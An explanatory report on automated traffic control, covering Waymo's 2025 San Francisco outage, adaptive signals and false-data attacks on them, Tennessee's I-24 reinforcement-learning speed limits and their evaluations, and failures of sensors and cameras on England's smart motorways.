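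Waymo (2026) described the outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The first signals failed around noon, and for the first few hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble, as they had in earlier outages. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and remote staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. At about 5.55 pm, the company suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

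A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer 20 a minute between them. If 25 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, a hundred cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five minutes. The waiting cars hold up other traffic, including other Waymo cars, which may then ask for help too. Waymo's actual staffing is unknown because, at a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to vehicles.

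Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. It also counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The company says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

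In its account of the hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts each stop as a separate vehicle, since it is nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. But the agency's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits the company's percentages.

At least three of the stopped Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services, according to the transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

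Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do and the company kept sending them into the area for hours after the first signals failed. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Remote staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

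Waymo says it has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This eases the bottleneck by relying less on remote staff. Whether it is safe depends on how often those staff used to correct the car at a dark junction, a figure the filing does not give. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

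California tightened its rules in April 2026, partly to carry out an earlier state law. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles. The new standards for remote staff cover qualifications, permits and training, but the announcement includes no minimum number of staff per fleet.

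The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later robotaxis stalled again, this time in the crowds at the city's Independence Day fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks couldn't reach some of them through the traffic and that removals took up to four hours. The city had set up a geofence, a digital boundary, to manage traffic in the area. Crowds, not dead signals, blocked the streets, so a map of blacked-out regions would not have helped. The mayor asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and share live data with the city.

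Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules. The county transportation authority wants detailed requirements for disaster plans, and possibly mandatory limits on service during high-risk events. SFTWA, which represents taxi workers, also wants to cap the number of vehicles.

The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in November 2026 before a forecast storm, after several days of talks with the city. Several of its cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. A planned pause avoids the bottleneck, but companies can't plan one before an earthquake or a substation fire.

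### Why some agencies switched adaptive control off

Some road agencies have given up adaptive control by choice and gone back to simpler signals. The National Academies' *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*, a survey published in 2010, collected their reasons. The systems were rule-based, not learned. Only a few agencies had turned theirs off, and they gave little detail, but the survey lists these factors:

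- poorly placed detectors and other operating problems
- budget cuts, staff reassignments and construction work that removed many detectors, all at the same time
- operating problems that led one agency to return most of its junctions to coordinated actuated control
- incompatibility with ramp metering, the signals that control how fast cars enter a motorway
- no operational benefit, together with hardware and software faults

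Thirty agencies, or 73 per cent of those interviewed, would install the same adaptive system again. Among the rest, the most common objection was the cost of operation and maintenance, followed by a lack of expertise in the agency. About 90 per cent of agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions would repeat the purchase, compared with 47 per cent of those with fewer. The National Academies attribute this gap mostly to the larger users' greater resources. Satisfaction could also explain the larger systems, since an agency that likes its system is more likely to extend it.

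Users' complaints show why adaptive control needs staff who can diagnose problems, while a conventional system mainly needs staff who can repair equipment. Some users called the system a black box whose decisions they found hard to explain, although its formulas were available to engineers. Others saw it skip phases, so that some movements missed their green. One agency had bought microwave detectors for about half of its links to save money and found them extremely unreliable. The Federal Highway Administration, summarising a handbook on signal systems, says that agencies wrongly assume new technology will need less maintenance and then budget for too few staff.

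In hindsight, some agencies would have tried coordinated actuated control first. Agencies that replaced an old fixed timetable directly with an adaptive system couldn't tell how much of the improvement a cheaper upgrade would have brought. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation* (2012) draws the same lesson from the survey and warns that publicity can raise expectations too high. Agencies need the same comparison when they evaluate today's learned controllers.

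### Intruders and false data

In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), an early study of signal security, University of Michigan researchers tested signals in use, with a road agency's permission. They found that they could reach the network and change the lights. The conflict monitor still prevented conflicting greens, but an intruder could have caused long queues or forced junctions into flashing mode, and each flashing junction would then have needed a technician.

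Outsiders cannot easily judge how much cities have improved since. The City of Austin's *Traffic Signal Security Audit* (2011), for instance, is confidential under state laws that protect information about critical infrastructure.

An attacker can also falsify the traffic data a controller receives without tampering with the controller itself. Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework* describes Michigan research that treats this as a separate, indirect attack. Adaptive control is more exposed than a fixed timetable because the data affect the lights within seconds.

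At the University of Minnesota, Stern and Kiani tested the effect on learned control for *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (2026). They simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, using the county's peak and off-peak traffic figures. At each junction, a separate neural network chose the next signal phase from counts of arriving and departing vehicles. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning to reduce vehicles' total waiting time. For comparison, they ran a fixed timetable calculated with a standard formula.

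They then added imaginary vehicles to the counts at all four junctions, at five levels averaging from one to five vehicles. They ran each level ten times, along with a version without false data, and simulated 45 minutes of traffic.

| | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control, true data | Fewer stopped vehicles than the timetable | Generally fewer than the timetable, but queues unstable |
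| Learned control, false data | Worse as the false counts grew | Much worse than with true data |
| Fixed timetable | Unaffected by false data | Unaffected by false data, but queues unstable |

The researchers conclude that such attacks can significantly increase delay, but they measured the number of stopped vehicles and did not report delay in seconds. The off-peak results are clearer evidence because peak demand was so high that no controller kept the queues stable. The networks were trained for only ten runs of 200 steps each, and never on corrupted data. A better-trained controller might perform better under attack, or it might learn to rely on the counts even more.

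Stern proposes federation as a defence, in which junctions share their counts. If one junction reports 20 cars leaving towards the next and the next reports 40 arriving, the software can flag the mismatch or average the figures. The report's abstract presents federation as a way to overcome the weakness, but CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from the research centre that funded the work, makes clear that it was not simulated. Stern and Kiani did test networks that shared rewards with their immediate neighbours, which left fewer vehicles stopped than sharing across the whole network. The noise in that test averaged 0.11, far below the one to five imaginary vehicles in the attacks, so the result is little evidence of protection against them.

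In the same article Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof" against cyberattack, which is too strong. They ignore false live data because they follow a timetable, but an intruder who reaches the controller can change the timetable. Engineers also calculate timetables from traffic counts, and *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (2016) examines how tampering can affect fixed-time signals.

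Switching an attacked junction to a timetable or to actuated control is still the obvious response, but *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) concludes that this is not enough. In its simulation of a hundred junctions, learned control at three of them cut the average waiting time per trip from 154 seconds to about 102 when there was no attack. Under attack, a strategy designed for the purpose did better than ordinary actuated control. A city without such a strategy can still reasonably switch back as a stopgap.

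Someone first has to notice the attack. A detector that registers three extra cars looks normal, unlike one that registers no cars all day, so it triggers neither the fallbacks for failed equipment nor the conflict monitor. A maximum green time limits how long the false readings can delay real traffic in each cycle, but control room staff may learn of the problem only from the queue on the side road.

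## How does a learned system set speed limits on a live motorway?

Most of the learned controllers described so far ran only in simulators. On Interstate 24 in Tennessee, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning began setting speed limits for real traffic on 8 March 2024. Every 30 seconds it chooses a limit for each of 67 overhead gantries along a 17-mile stretch between Nashville and Murfreesboro that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Fixed rules then check its choices and sometimes replace them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, call it the first field deployment of its kind. Most of them work at Vanderbilt University, which developed the neural network, so they are assessing their own system.

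The signs were in use before the learned policy. Tennessee's transport department switched them on in June 2023 with rule-based software that displayed a legal limit close to the measured speed of traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) dates the first version of the current decision-support software to September 2023 and the final version to March 2024.

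The learned policy is probably still running, though the last explicit confirmation dates from 2025. Castro and Barbour (2025) report in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, the Tennessee Department of Transportation's own evaluation, that the control room uses the software full time. The department's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* describes a project team still managing the corridor, but the team could also be doing that if the department had gone back to the older rules.

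### One policy, trained on eight simulated signs

The developers had planned to build the software using data from the road, but supply problems delayed the gantries and radar until June 2023, so they used a traffic simulator instead. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) concludes that model development should ideally wait until the sensors produce reliable data.

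The simulated road was a seven-mile, four-lane stretch of the westbound motorway, joined by a busy slip road. Eight signs stood half a mile apart before the junction. The simulation covered two hours. Heavy traffic built up a queue in the first hour, and the developers halved the traffic on the main road in the second so that the queue could clear. They assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, because they expected low compliance on the real motorway. Many more drivers could slow down, since a driver who obeys also holds back those behind.

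Every sign uses the same trained network, which is why a policy trained on eight signs could run 67. Before the launch, the developers tested it on a simulated copy of the full westbound road with 34 signs. At each update, the network receives five numbers for the sign in question:

- the speed of traffic at the sign's own radar sensor
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
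- the speed at the next sign upstream
- the occupancy at the next sign upstream
- the limit the software has just chosen for the next sign downstream

The network then picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The speeds and occupancies are averages over the last 90 seconds, which smooths out noise but makes the network slower to detect a sudden queue.

During training, the reward at each step was a weighted sum of three terms:

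r = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

The adaptability term penalised a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term rewarded gradual reductions in the limit across neighbouring signs before the tail of a queue, and the mobility term rewarded a high limit when the road was clear enough. The reward used smooth slowdowns as a proxy for safety and did not count crashes, so data from the road are needed to determine whether the policy prevents them.

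### Four rules between the network and the signs

The software sets limits sign by sign against the direction of travel, starting at the sign farthest downstream. Its first rule comes from the US traffic manual, the MUTCD, which allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. Action masking, which Kwesiga and colleagues also used for their signals, enforces this by removing options that would break the rule before the network chooses. If the next sign downstream shows a limit of *a*, the highest limit the network can choose for the current sign is *a* + 10 mph.

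If the sign at the tail of a queue shows 30, the next sign upstream can show only 30 or 40. If it shows 40, the sign before it can show at most 50, and the one before that at most 60. A single 30 therefore lowers the limit over the previous mile and a half within one update, whatever the network has learned about queues. The rule doesn't restrict how quickly limits rise again once drivers are past the congestion.

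The second rule, speed matching, keeps posted limits near the real speed of traffic, because control room staff want limits they can explain to motorists. It applies only when the network chooses one of the extremes, 30 or 70 mph. If the network chooses 30, the software posts the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, as long as that is no more than 10 mph above the downstream sign. For example, with traffic at 47 mph and the downstream sign at 50, a choice of 30 becomes 50. If the network chooses 70 in dense traffic, the software also posts the rounded-up speed.

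This rule does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60 mph, so speed matching would not lower the limit if the network chose 60 while traffic was moving at 20. The penalty during training makes such a choice unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Speed matching also makes it harder to dissolve stop-and-go waves. Some control methods dissolve these waves by slowing approaching traffic to well below its current speed. On 14 kilometres of the Dutch A12, an algorithm called SPECIALIST, which calculates limits from a model of such waves, resolved nearly 80 per cent of them when it was active. The Tennessee signs can't do much of this slowing because their limits have to follow the traffic, so they mainly warn drivers.

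The third rule caps each sign at its local maximum. This is 70 on most of the road and 65 or 55 on some stretches, and operators can lower it during roadworks. The software applies the cap after the 10 mph rule and, in the published sequence of steps, does not run that rule again. If an operator capped a single sign at 40 on an otherwise clear road, the software could still assign 70 to the sign before it. Operators can avoid this by stepping the caps down over several signs, and a later check might also catch it.

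The last rule removes isolated peaks, where one sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours. A driver who passed 30, 60 and 50 would speed up for half a mile, then have to slow down. The software replaces the middle value with the higher of its two neighbours, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50. It leaves longer peaks alone, such as 30, 60, 50, 40. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, gives the rule with the lower neighbour instead, which would have produced 30, 30, 50. Anyone who checks the signs against the rules needs to know which version is running.

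### What is left for the control room

The decision-support software can't post a limit by itself. It sends its results to SmartWay CS, the control room's traffic management program, which checks that they satisfy the constraints and then changes the signs. This second check can catch a programming error in the first program, but not a false sensor reading. If the radar reported free-flowing traffic where cars were standing still, a limit of 70 could satisfy every constraint. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what a sign shows when SmartWay rejects a limit or the link between the two programs fails.

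Operators watch the road on camera, record crashes and lane closures in SmartWay, and enter the special maximums, but they do not approve the limits the software sets. The software updates each of the 67 signs 2,880 times a day, which comes to 192,960 decisions a day, or 134 a minute. The logs for the first six months contain 34,032,683 decisions, about 185,000 a day. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million for the first year, almost exactly what continuous running would produce.

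An operator spending three seconds on each limit would need 161 hours to approve one day's output. If the operator approved all 67 limits together, a new set would need approval every 30 seconds, or 960 sets in an eight-hour shift. The people in the control room are on the loop at best, and they influence the limits mostly through what they enter beforehand.

For other measures on the corridor, such as new signal timings on the parallel road, the software recommends a response and an operator decides. Castro and Barbour, who write that the system must "get the operator to do it", set out to measure success partly by how few of these recommendations operators modify or ignore. That number is a poor measure of oversight because it also falls when operators stop checking, a common problem for people who supervise automation. Counting how often operators rejected a bad recommendation would be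 more useful.

When a speed limit drops at an unusual time or place, some control room staff turn the nearest cameras to look for a crash. The software then directs the attention of the people who are supposed to be watching it. This speeds up their response to incidents the software detects, but doesn't help them find the ones it misses.

The most thorough human checking takes place before a new version goes live. The developers first run each release at Vanderbilt for about a month in an open-loop trial, in which it receives live traffic data but is not connected to the signs. Testers then connect the release to SmartWay and go through a checklist of responses. If it passes this acceptance test, the department installs it, while a copy at Vanderbilt runs alongside so that the developers can spot problems. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process.

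An open-loop trial can reveal a limit that makes no sense for the traffic on the road, but not how drivers would have reacted to it or how their reaction would have changed the next sensor readings. The developers had to learn that from the live system.

These tests are less useful if the policy changes between releases. Castro and Barbour write that the software is now learning from real-world scenarios and data. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the policy, describe it as trained in simulation and refined through tested releases. If the network did retrain itself on live traffic, the version setting the limits would no longer be the one that passed the acceptance test. The department should state which account is right.

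### How often the rules step in

The developers report that the learned policy operates up to 98 per cent of the time and that safety guards override it the rest of the time. That figure excludes signs with a local maximum below 70 and is averaged over the whole day, including quiet hours. The table shows how often the network's choice reached the sign unaltered between March and September 2024.

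| | All signs | Only signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Much of the gap between the columns is harmless. The network was trained as if every sign could show 70, so on a clear road it chooses 70 even at a sign with a maximum of 55, and the cap lowers it to 55. These corrections make up 16.1 per cent of westbound decisions over the day.

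The eastbound peak is a better test of the policy because the network's choices matter most to drivers then. The network also needs the most correction during this peak. Even at signs without a lower cap, the rules changed more than one choice in eight, mostly through speed matching.

The percentages also count a choice as the network's own even if action masking had already removed some of its options. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask. A figure of 98 per cent means that the later rules seldom overrode the network, which is some evidence that its simulator training carried over to the road. It does little to show whether the limits were right, because a limit can satisfy every rule and still fail to warn drivers of a queue.

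### Warnings and response times

The developers tested the warnings with a separate set of 276 cameras, which track individual vehicles over about four miles of the corridor. From this footage they calculated the paths of virtual cars on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever a car dropped below 30 mph between two signs, the last sign it had passed should have shown 30. A warning of 30 counted as false if the car never slowed to 40 mph or below before the next sign.

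The learned policy gave the correct warning in 88.6 per cent of cases, compared with 74.4 per cent for the older rule-based software, which ran in the background on the same sensor data. False warnings made up 1.6 per cent of the learned policy's warnings and 1.7 per cent of the older software's. The 14-percentage-point improvement in correct warnings is the strongest result for the learned policy, because both programs faced the same traffic and independent cameras provided the measurements.

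The policy still missed 11.4 per cent of the slowdowns. Some of these misses are mild, since a sign showing 40 counts as a miss when traffic ahead falls to 28. When the developers gave the same policy speeds from the cameras instead of the radar, correct warnings rose to 94.0 per cent, cutting the misses by about half. An agency with a limited budget might gain as much from better sensors as from another round of training.

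The measured accuracy also depends on which sensors are used to check it. When the developers scored the policy with the same radar data it used as input, it appeared to give 98.0 per cent of the warnings correctly. An agency that checks a system only against the system's own sensors will miss many of its errors, because anything the sensors failed to detect is also missing from the data used for the check.

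To measure response times, the developers reviewed radar plots from January to June 2024 and marked 546 unexpected jams, such as those that follow a crash. On average, the learned policy lowered the limits less than a minute after a jam began, while the rule-based software took 2.15 minutes. The control room recorded 337 of the jams, more than nine minutes after they began.

The nine-minute figure may overstate the gain, because it is measured up to the crash's entry in a database, and an operator may notice a crash and call for help before filling in the record. Until 8 March the policy was also running open loop, so some of its fast responses never reached drivers. The comparison with the older software is fairer, and there the gain was a little over a minute, in which a car at 60 mph travels more than a mile.

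### What happened to crashes

Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went live with the year after. They counted a sign as active when it showed a limit below the maximum of 70, since a sign showing the maximum gives no warning.

| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
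| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

A secondary crash is one that follows from an earlier crash, typically when a driver runs into the resulting queue. The paper's abstract reports a 26 per cent lower crash rate, apparently by adding the 14 per cent fall to the 12 per cent rise, which isn't a valid calculation. The total number of crashes hardly changed, but traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by roughly 5 per cent.

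Even this smaller improvement can't be credited to the learned policy, because the "after" year began in June 2023 and the policy controlled the signs for only its last three and a half months. The split between active and inactive signs is also uncertain. No signs existed in the first year, so the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to estimate when they would have been active. If this method overestimated active time compared with the real logs used a year later, some crashes would move from one row to the other without any change in safety. The fall of 2.6 crashes in one row and the rise of 2.9 in the other fit that explanation but don't prove it.

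The transport department's own comparison has similar problems. It reports 11 per cent fewer fatal collisions, a fall from nine a year to eight. Castro and Barbour acknowledge that it was hard to tell which part of the project had caused a change. The corridor also gained longer slip roads, lane control signs and better traffic signals on the parallel road.

Gu and Han (2025) made a better comparison in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*. They work at the University of Tennessee and did not build the system, although the transport department funded them. They used three other stretches of motorway around Nashville to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had without the speed limit and lane control signs. They estimated 1,314 rear-end crashes over two years and counted 1,130, which is 14.0 per cent fewer. Crashes that only damaged property were 3.8 per cent below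 the estimate. The larger effect on rear-end crashes makes sense because the signs warn of queues.

Their count of secondary crashes is less encouraging for the learned policy. The total fell by 18 per cent, from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, well short of the halving that the developers found. There were 97 in the last year before the signs, 78 in the first year with them and 96 in the second. That second year, from July 2024 to June 2025, was the only full year under the learned policy. The figures give no sign that the policy did better than the old rules, but they don't show that it did worse either, because traffic had grown and yearly counts this small vary by chance.

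The signs may also have slowed people down. Gu and Han found that congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think the signs' cautious settings are a likely cause, but westbound journeys were already getting about three minutes longer each year before the signs arrived.

This disagreement about delay largely explains why the two evaluations differ so much on the project's value. Castro and Barbour calculate benefits of 4.98 times the cost, partly because they count savings in travel time. Gu and Han found that delays had risen, so they counted only prevented crashes and arrived at 1.13. Even that figure depends on a doubtful claim that the signs reduced crashes with serious injuries by 18.1 per cent. Their table lists 34 such crashes against an estimate of 29, which would be an increase. Without the savings from the claimed reduction, the ratio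 drops to about 0.93, and the project no longer pays for itself within ten years.

Any benefit depends on whether drivers follow the signs. Gu and Han measured compliance between September 2023 and April 2024, mostly before the learned policy went live. It was lowest in the fast lane and in morning traffic towards Nashville. Even the better figures for the slow lanes may overstate compliance, because a limit that matches the speed of a traffic jam is easy to obey. Gu and Han recommend targeted police checks or automated enforcement during congestion. The limits are already legally binding, according to NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes*, and drivers who ignore them can get a ticket. Cameras would make enforcement more consistent, but a wrong limit could then lead to a wrongful penalty, as has happened in England.

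## What have England's smart motorways shown about automated control that fails?

On England's smart motorways, unlike on I-24, cameras enforce the speed limits that software puts on the signs, so an error can lead to a driver being fined or losing their licence. These roads make up 446 of the 4,566 miles managed by National Highways, a government-owned company. On all-lane running smart motorways, the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, so a driver who breaks down between emergency areas may have to stop in front of moving traffic. The government cancelled plans for new smart motorways in April 2023 because of cost and low public confidence, but the existing ones remain in use.

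### From a stopped car to a closed lane

A driver stranded on a motorway without a hard shoulder depends on a series of steps carried out by equipment and staff. The Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that monitors National Highways, describes most of these steps in its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026).

1. A roadside radar tracks passing vehicles and sends an alert when one stops.
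2. An operator in a regional control room finds the vehicle on CCTV and confirms the problem.
3. The operator puts a red X over the blocked lane and lowers the speed limit on the signs.
4. Enforcement cameras record drivers who speed or ignore the red X, and the police decide whether to penalise them.

An operator confirms each stopped vehicle before a lane is closed, so people are in the loop for that decision. They are on the loop for routine speed limits, because a system called MIDAS measures the speed and volume of traffic and changes those limits automatically.

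Nearly all of this automation follows written rules and does not use machine learning. Its failures still matter for learned systems, because a neural network setting the speed limits would depend on the same sensors, signs, power supply and cameras. Written rules are also easier for engineers to inspect than a neural network, but these cameras still recorded lawful drivers as speeding for at least four years before anyone noticed.

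### How often the radar finds a stopped vehicle

National Highways tests the radar once a year. Staff go through 24 hours of CCTV footage from each site, note every vehicle that stopped, except those queuing in congestion, and check whether the radar sent an alert.

The detection rate is the share of stopped vehicles that the radar found. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that matched no stopped vehicle. A very sensitive radar could find most stopped vehicles but also raise many false alerts, and its operators would waste time looking at empty road.

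| | Target | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 80% | 86% | 85% |
| False discovery rate | Below 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time from stop to alert | At most 20 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Sites tested | | 12 | 25 |
| Stopped vehicles in the test | | 476 | 926 |

The 2024 results cover fewer sites because National Highways had switched off much of the technology while it built 151 extra emergency areas. The regulator therefore advises caution in comparing the two years.

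The system met all three national targets in both years, but detection and speed are measured separately, which makes the targets easier to meet. In 2025 the radar found 786 of the 926 stopped vehicles, and 88 per cent of those 786 within 20 seconds, the time a car at 70 mph takes to travel about 625 metres. The radar therefore found about 692 vehicles, or 75 per cent of all that stopped, within that time. For the other quarter, the alert came late or not at all.

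The measurement also ends when the alert goes out, so none of the three targets covers the time the operator then needs to find the vehicle on camera and set the signs. The targets don't cover stops outside the radar's view either. National Highways has to cover at least 95 per cent of the all-lane-running network, and the test counts only vehicles inside the covered area. If a bush grows in front of a radar, a car that stops behind it may not count as a miss.

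National averages also hide weak sites. Of the 75 results in 2025 (three for each site), 13 fell short of the target. The Office of Rail and Road writes that all 13 were close to it, but this is hard to reconcile with its own figures for junctions 32 to 35a of the M1, where alerts took 47.5 seconds on average. The radar found 13 stopped vehicles there, ten of them within 20 seconds, so the alerts for the other three must have taken at least 139 seconds on average.

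Another stretch of the M1, between junctions 13 and 16, has missed the detection target three years running. In 2025 the radar there detected 22 of 29 vehicles, two short of the number needed to pass. Three failures in a row deserve a closer look, although a single one could be bad luck with numbers this small. National Highways told the regulator that separate equipment faults had affected the 2023 and 2024 tests and that it had repaired them. It has since set up a working group to analyse missed vehicles and planned closer monitoring of poorly performing sites.

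The false discovery rate is less certain than the detection rate, because CCTV footage often doesn't show whether an alert was genuine. Between junctions 16 and 19 of the M1, the radar sent 428 alerts, of which the testers could verify only 91. Twelve of the 91 were false, which gives the published rate of 13 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent, depending on how many of the other 337 were false. The regulator also mislabelled a column in its results by site. Taken literally, the heading means that 70 of the 71 verified alerts on one stretch of the M20 were false, when 70 were genuine.

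Longer tests would help with both problems, and National Highways is looking into using video analytics to run them. It is also studying whether its safety measures have reduced the number and length of stops in live lanes. This will be hard to determine because it now records more such stops than before it built the new emergency areas, and one possible reason is that its equipment has become better at detecting them. The regulator expects no firm conclusions before 2028.

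### When the motorway loses its equipment

All-lane-running motorways had 280 power or system outages in 2025, up from 266 in 2024. Power cuts caused 207 of them, up from 146, while outages from failures or maintenance of National Highways' own systems fell from 120 to 73.

Control room staff usually learn of an unexpected power cut from a notification in their own system and then confirm it with the electricity network operator. Planned cuts can also come without warning, because the network operator has to warn National Highways only where the supply has a meter, and many roadside supplies had none. National Highways has therefore been fitting meters, and the share of power cuts that were planned rose from 29 to 44 per cent in a year. With notice, it can arrange patrols before the equipment loses power.

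The regulator examined seven outages from 2025 in detail. Five of them show how much the losses varied.

| Start | Place | What stopped working | Recorded duration | What National Highways did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Whole network, except CCTV in two tunnels | All CCTV, then all emergency roadside telephones | 3.5 hours | Lower speeds, patrols |
| 28 June | M25, about 1.3 km | Radar, MIDAS, signs, signals and CCTV, after an unplanned power cut | 33 hours 40 minutes | Lower speeds, patrols |
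| 6 July | M3 | Three neighbouring CCTV cameras | Nearly 8 days | Lower speeds, patrols |
| 5 November | M6 | Two message signs, two CCTV cameras and MIDAS, during a planned power cut | 7 hours | Lower speeds |
| 10 November | M4 | MIDAS and emergency telephones, while staff replaced damaged hardware | Over 4 days, though the roadside equipment was back within 48 hours | Lane closure, warning signs |

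The radar was not listed among the systems lost in the national CCTV failure in April, but operators could no longer look at a stopped vehicle before closing the lane. The M25 power cut affected a shorter stretch of road but was much worse for anyone who broke down there, because it disabled every step of the chain at once. The signs also lost power, so drivers presumably had to learn of the lower speed before they reached the affected stretch.

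Lower speeds help a driver who comes upon a stationary car without warning. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier for traffic signals, a car needs about 195 metres to stop from 70 mph and about 106 metres from 50 mph. Patrols can substitute for radar in finding stationary cars, but they are slower. If a patrol passed every 20 minutes, a driver who broke down at a random moment would wait ten minutes on average for an officer, compared with 16 seconds for a radar alert.

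The recorded length of an outage is a poor guide to its danger. National Highways logged maintenance on DYNAC, its control room software, as a 31-day outage, but it affected road users for one night. Another system outage lasted more than six days but affected no roadside equipment. The company has since improved its records so that staff can identify such cases without investigating each one.

Ageing equipment causes further gaps. In 2022 the regulator found that technology on smart motorways was not available as often as it should be, and National Highways committed £105 million to replacing it. The programme was due to finish in March 2025, but by the end of January 2026 it had delivered 92 per cent of the planned equipment, with the rest expected by April. Causes of the delay included component shortages, poor records of roadside equipment, and new message signs that needed different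 brackets.

In July, the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported in its *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance 2025 to 2026* (2026) that the company had also missed its separate commitment to renew signs. It questioned how far the company had learned from repeated delays with the same causes. Across the whole network, message signs were available only about 90 per cent of the time in 2025, against a target of 95 per cent. Drivers rely on these signs for warnings about stranded vehicles, so better radar does little to help when the signs are out of order.

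### Cameras out of step with the signs

A camera that enforces a variable speed limit needs accurate data on the limit displayed when each car passed. On 154 HADECS3X cameras, that data could be out of date because of a fault that goes back to an upgrade begun in 2019. The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped* puts the delay between sign and camera at around ten seconds.

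The effect depended on which way the limit had changed. Suppose that a driver passes at 55 mph five seconds after the change:

| Change on the sign | Limit the camera still applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 60 mph | 40 mph | The camera records a lawful driver as speeding |
| From 60 to 40 mph | 60 mph | The camera misses a driver who is speeding |

Some delay before a camera starts enforcing a lower limit is reasonable, because drivers need time to slow down, but with the same delay after a limit rises, the camera catches people who are obeying the sign. A rule that applied the highest limit shown in the previous 20 seconds would protect lawful drivers in both cases, as long as the camera had an accurate record of the sign, though it would let some speeding go unpunished.

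Rapid changes to the speed limit made the problem worse. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra*, an Italian account, describes limits that changed and soon changed back while the camera was still using an old value. It puts the camera's delay at 17.33 seconds. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* gives the same figure but describes it as a programmed delay, which may have let drivers escape fines after a limit dropped. The ten-second and 17-second figures may therefore describe different parts of the process.

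A camera fault that appears only when speed limits change will appear more often if software changes the limits more often. A learned system that updates its signs every 30 seconds could therefore cause many more camera errors, even if every limit it chose was sensible.

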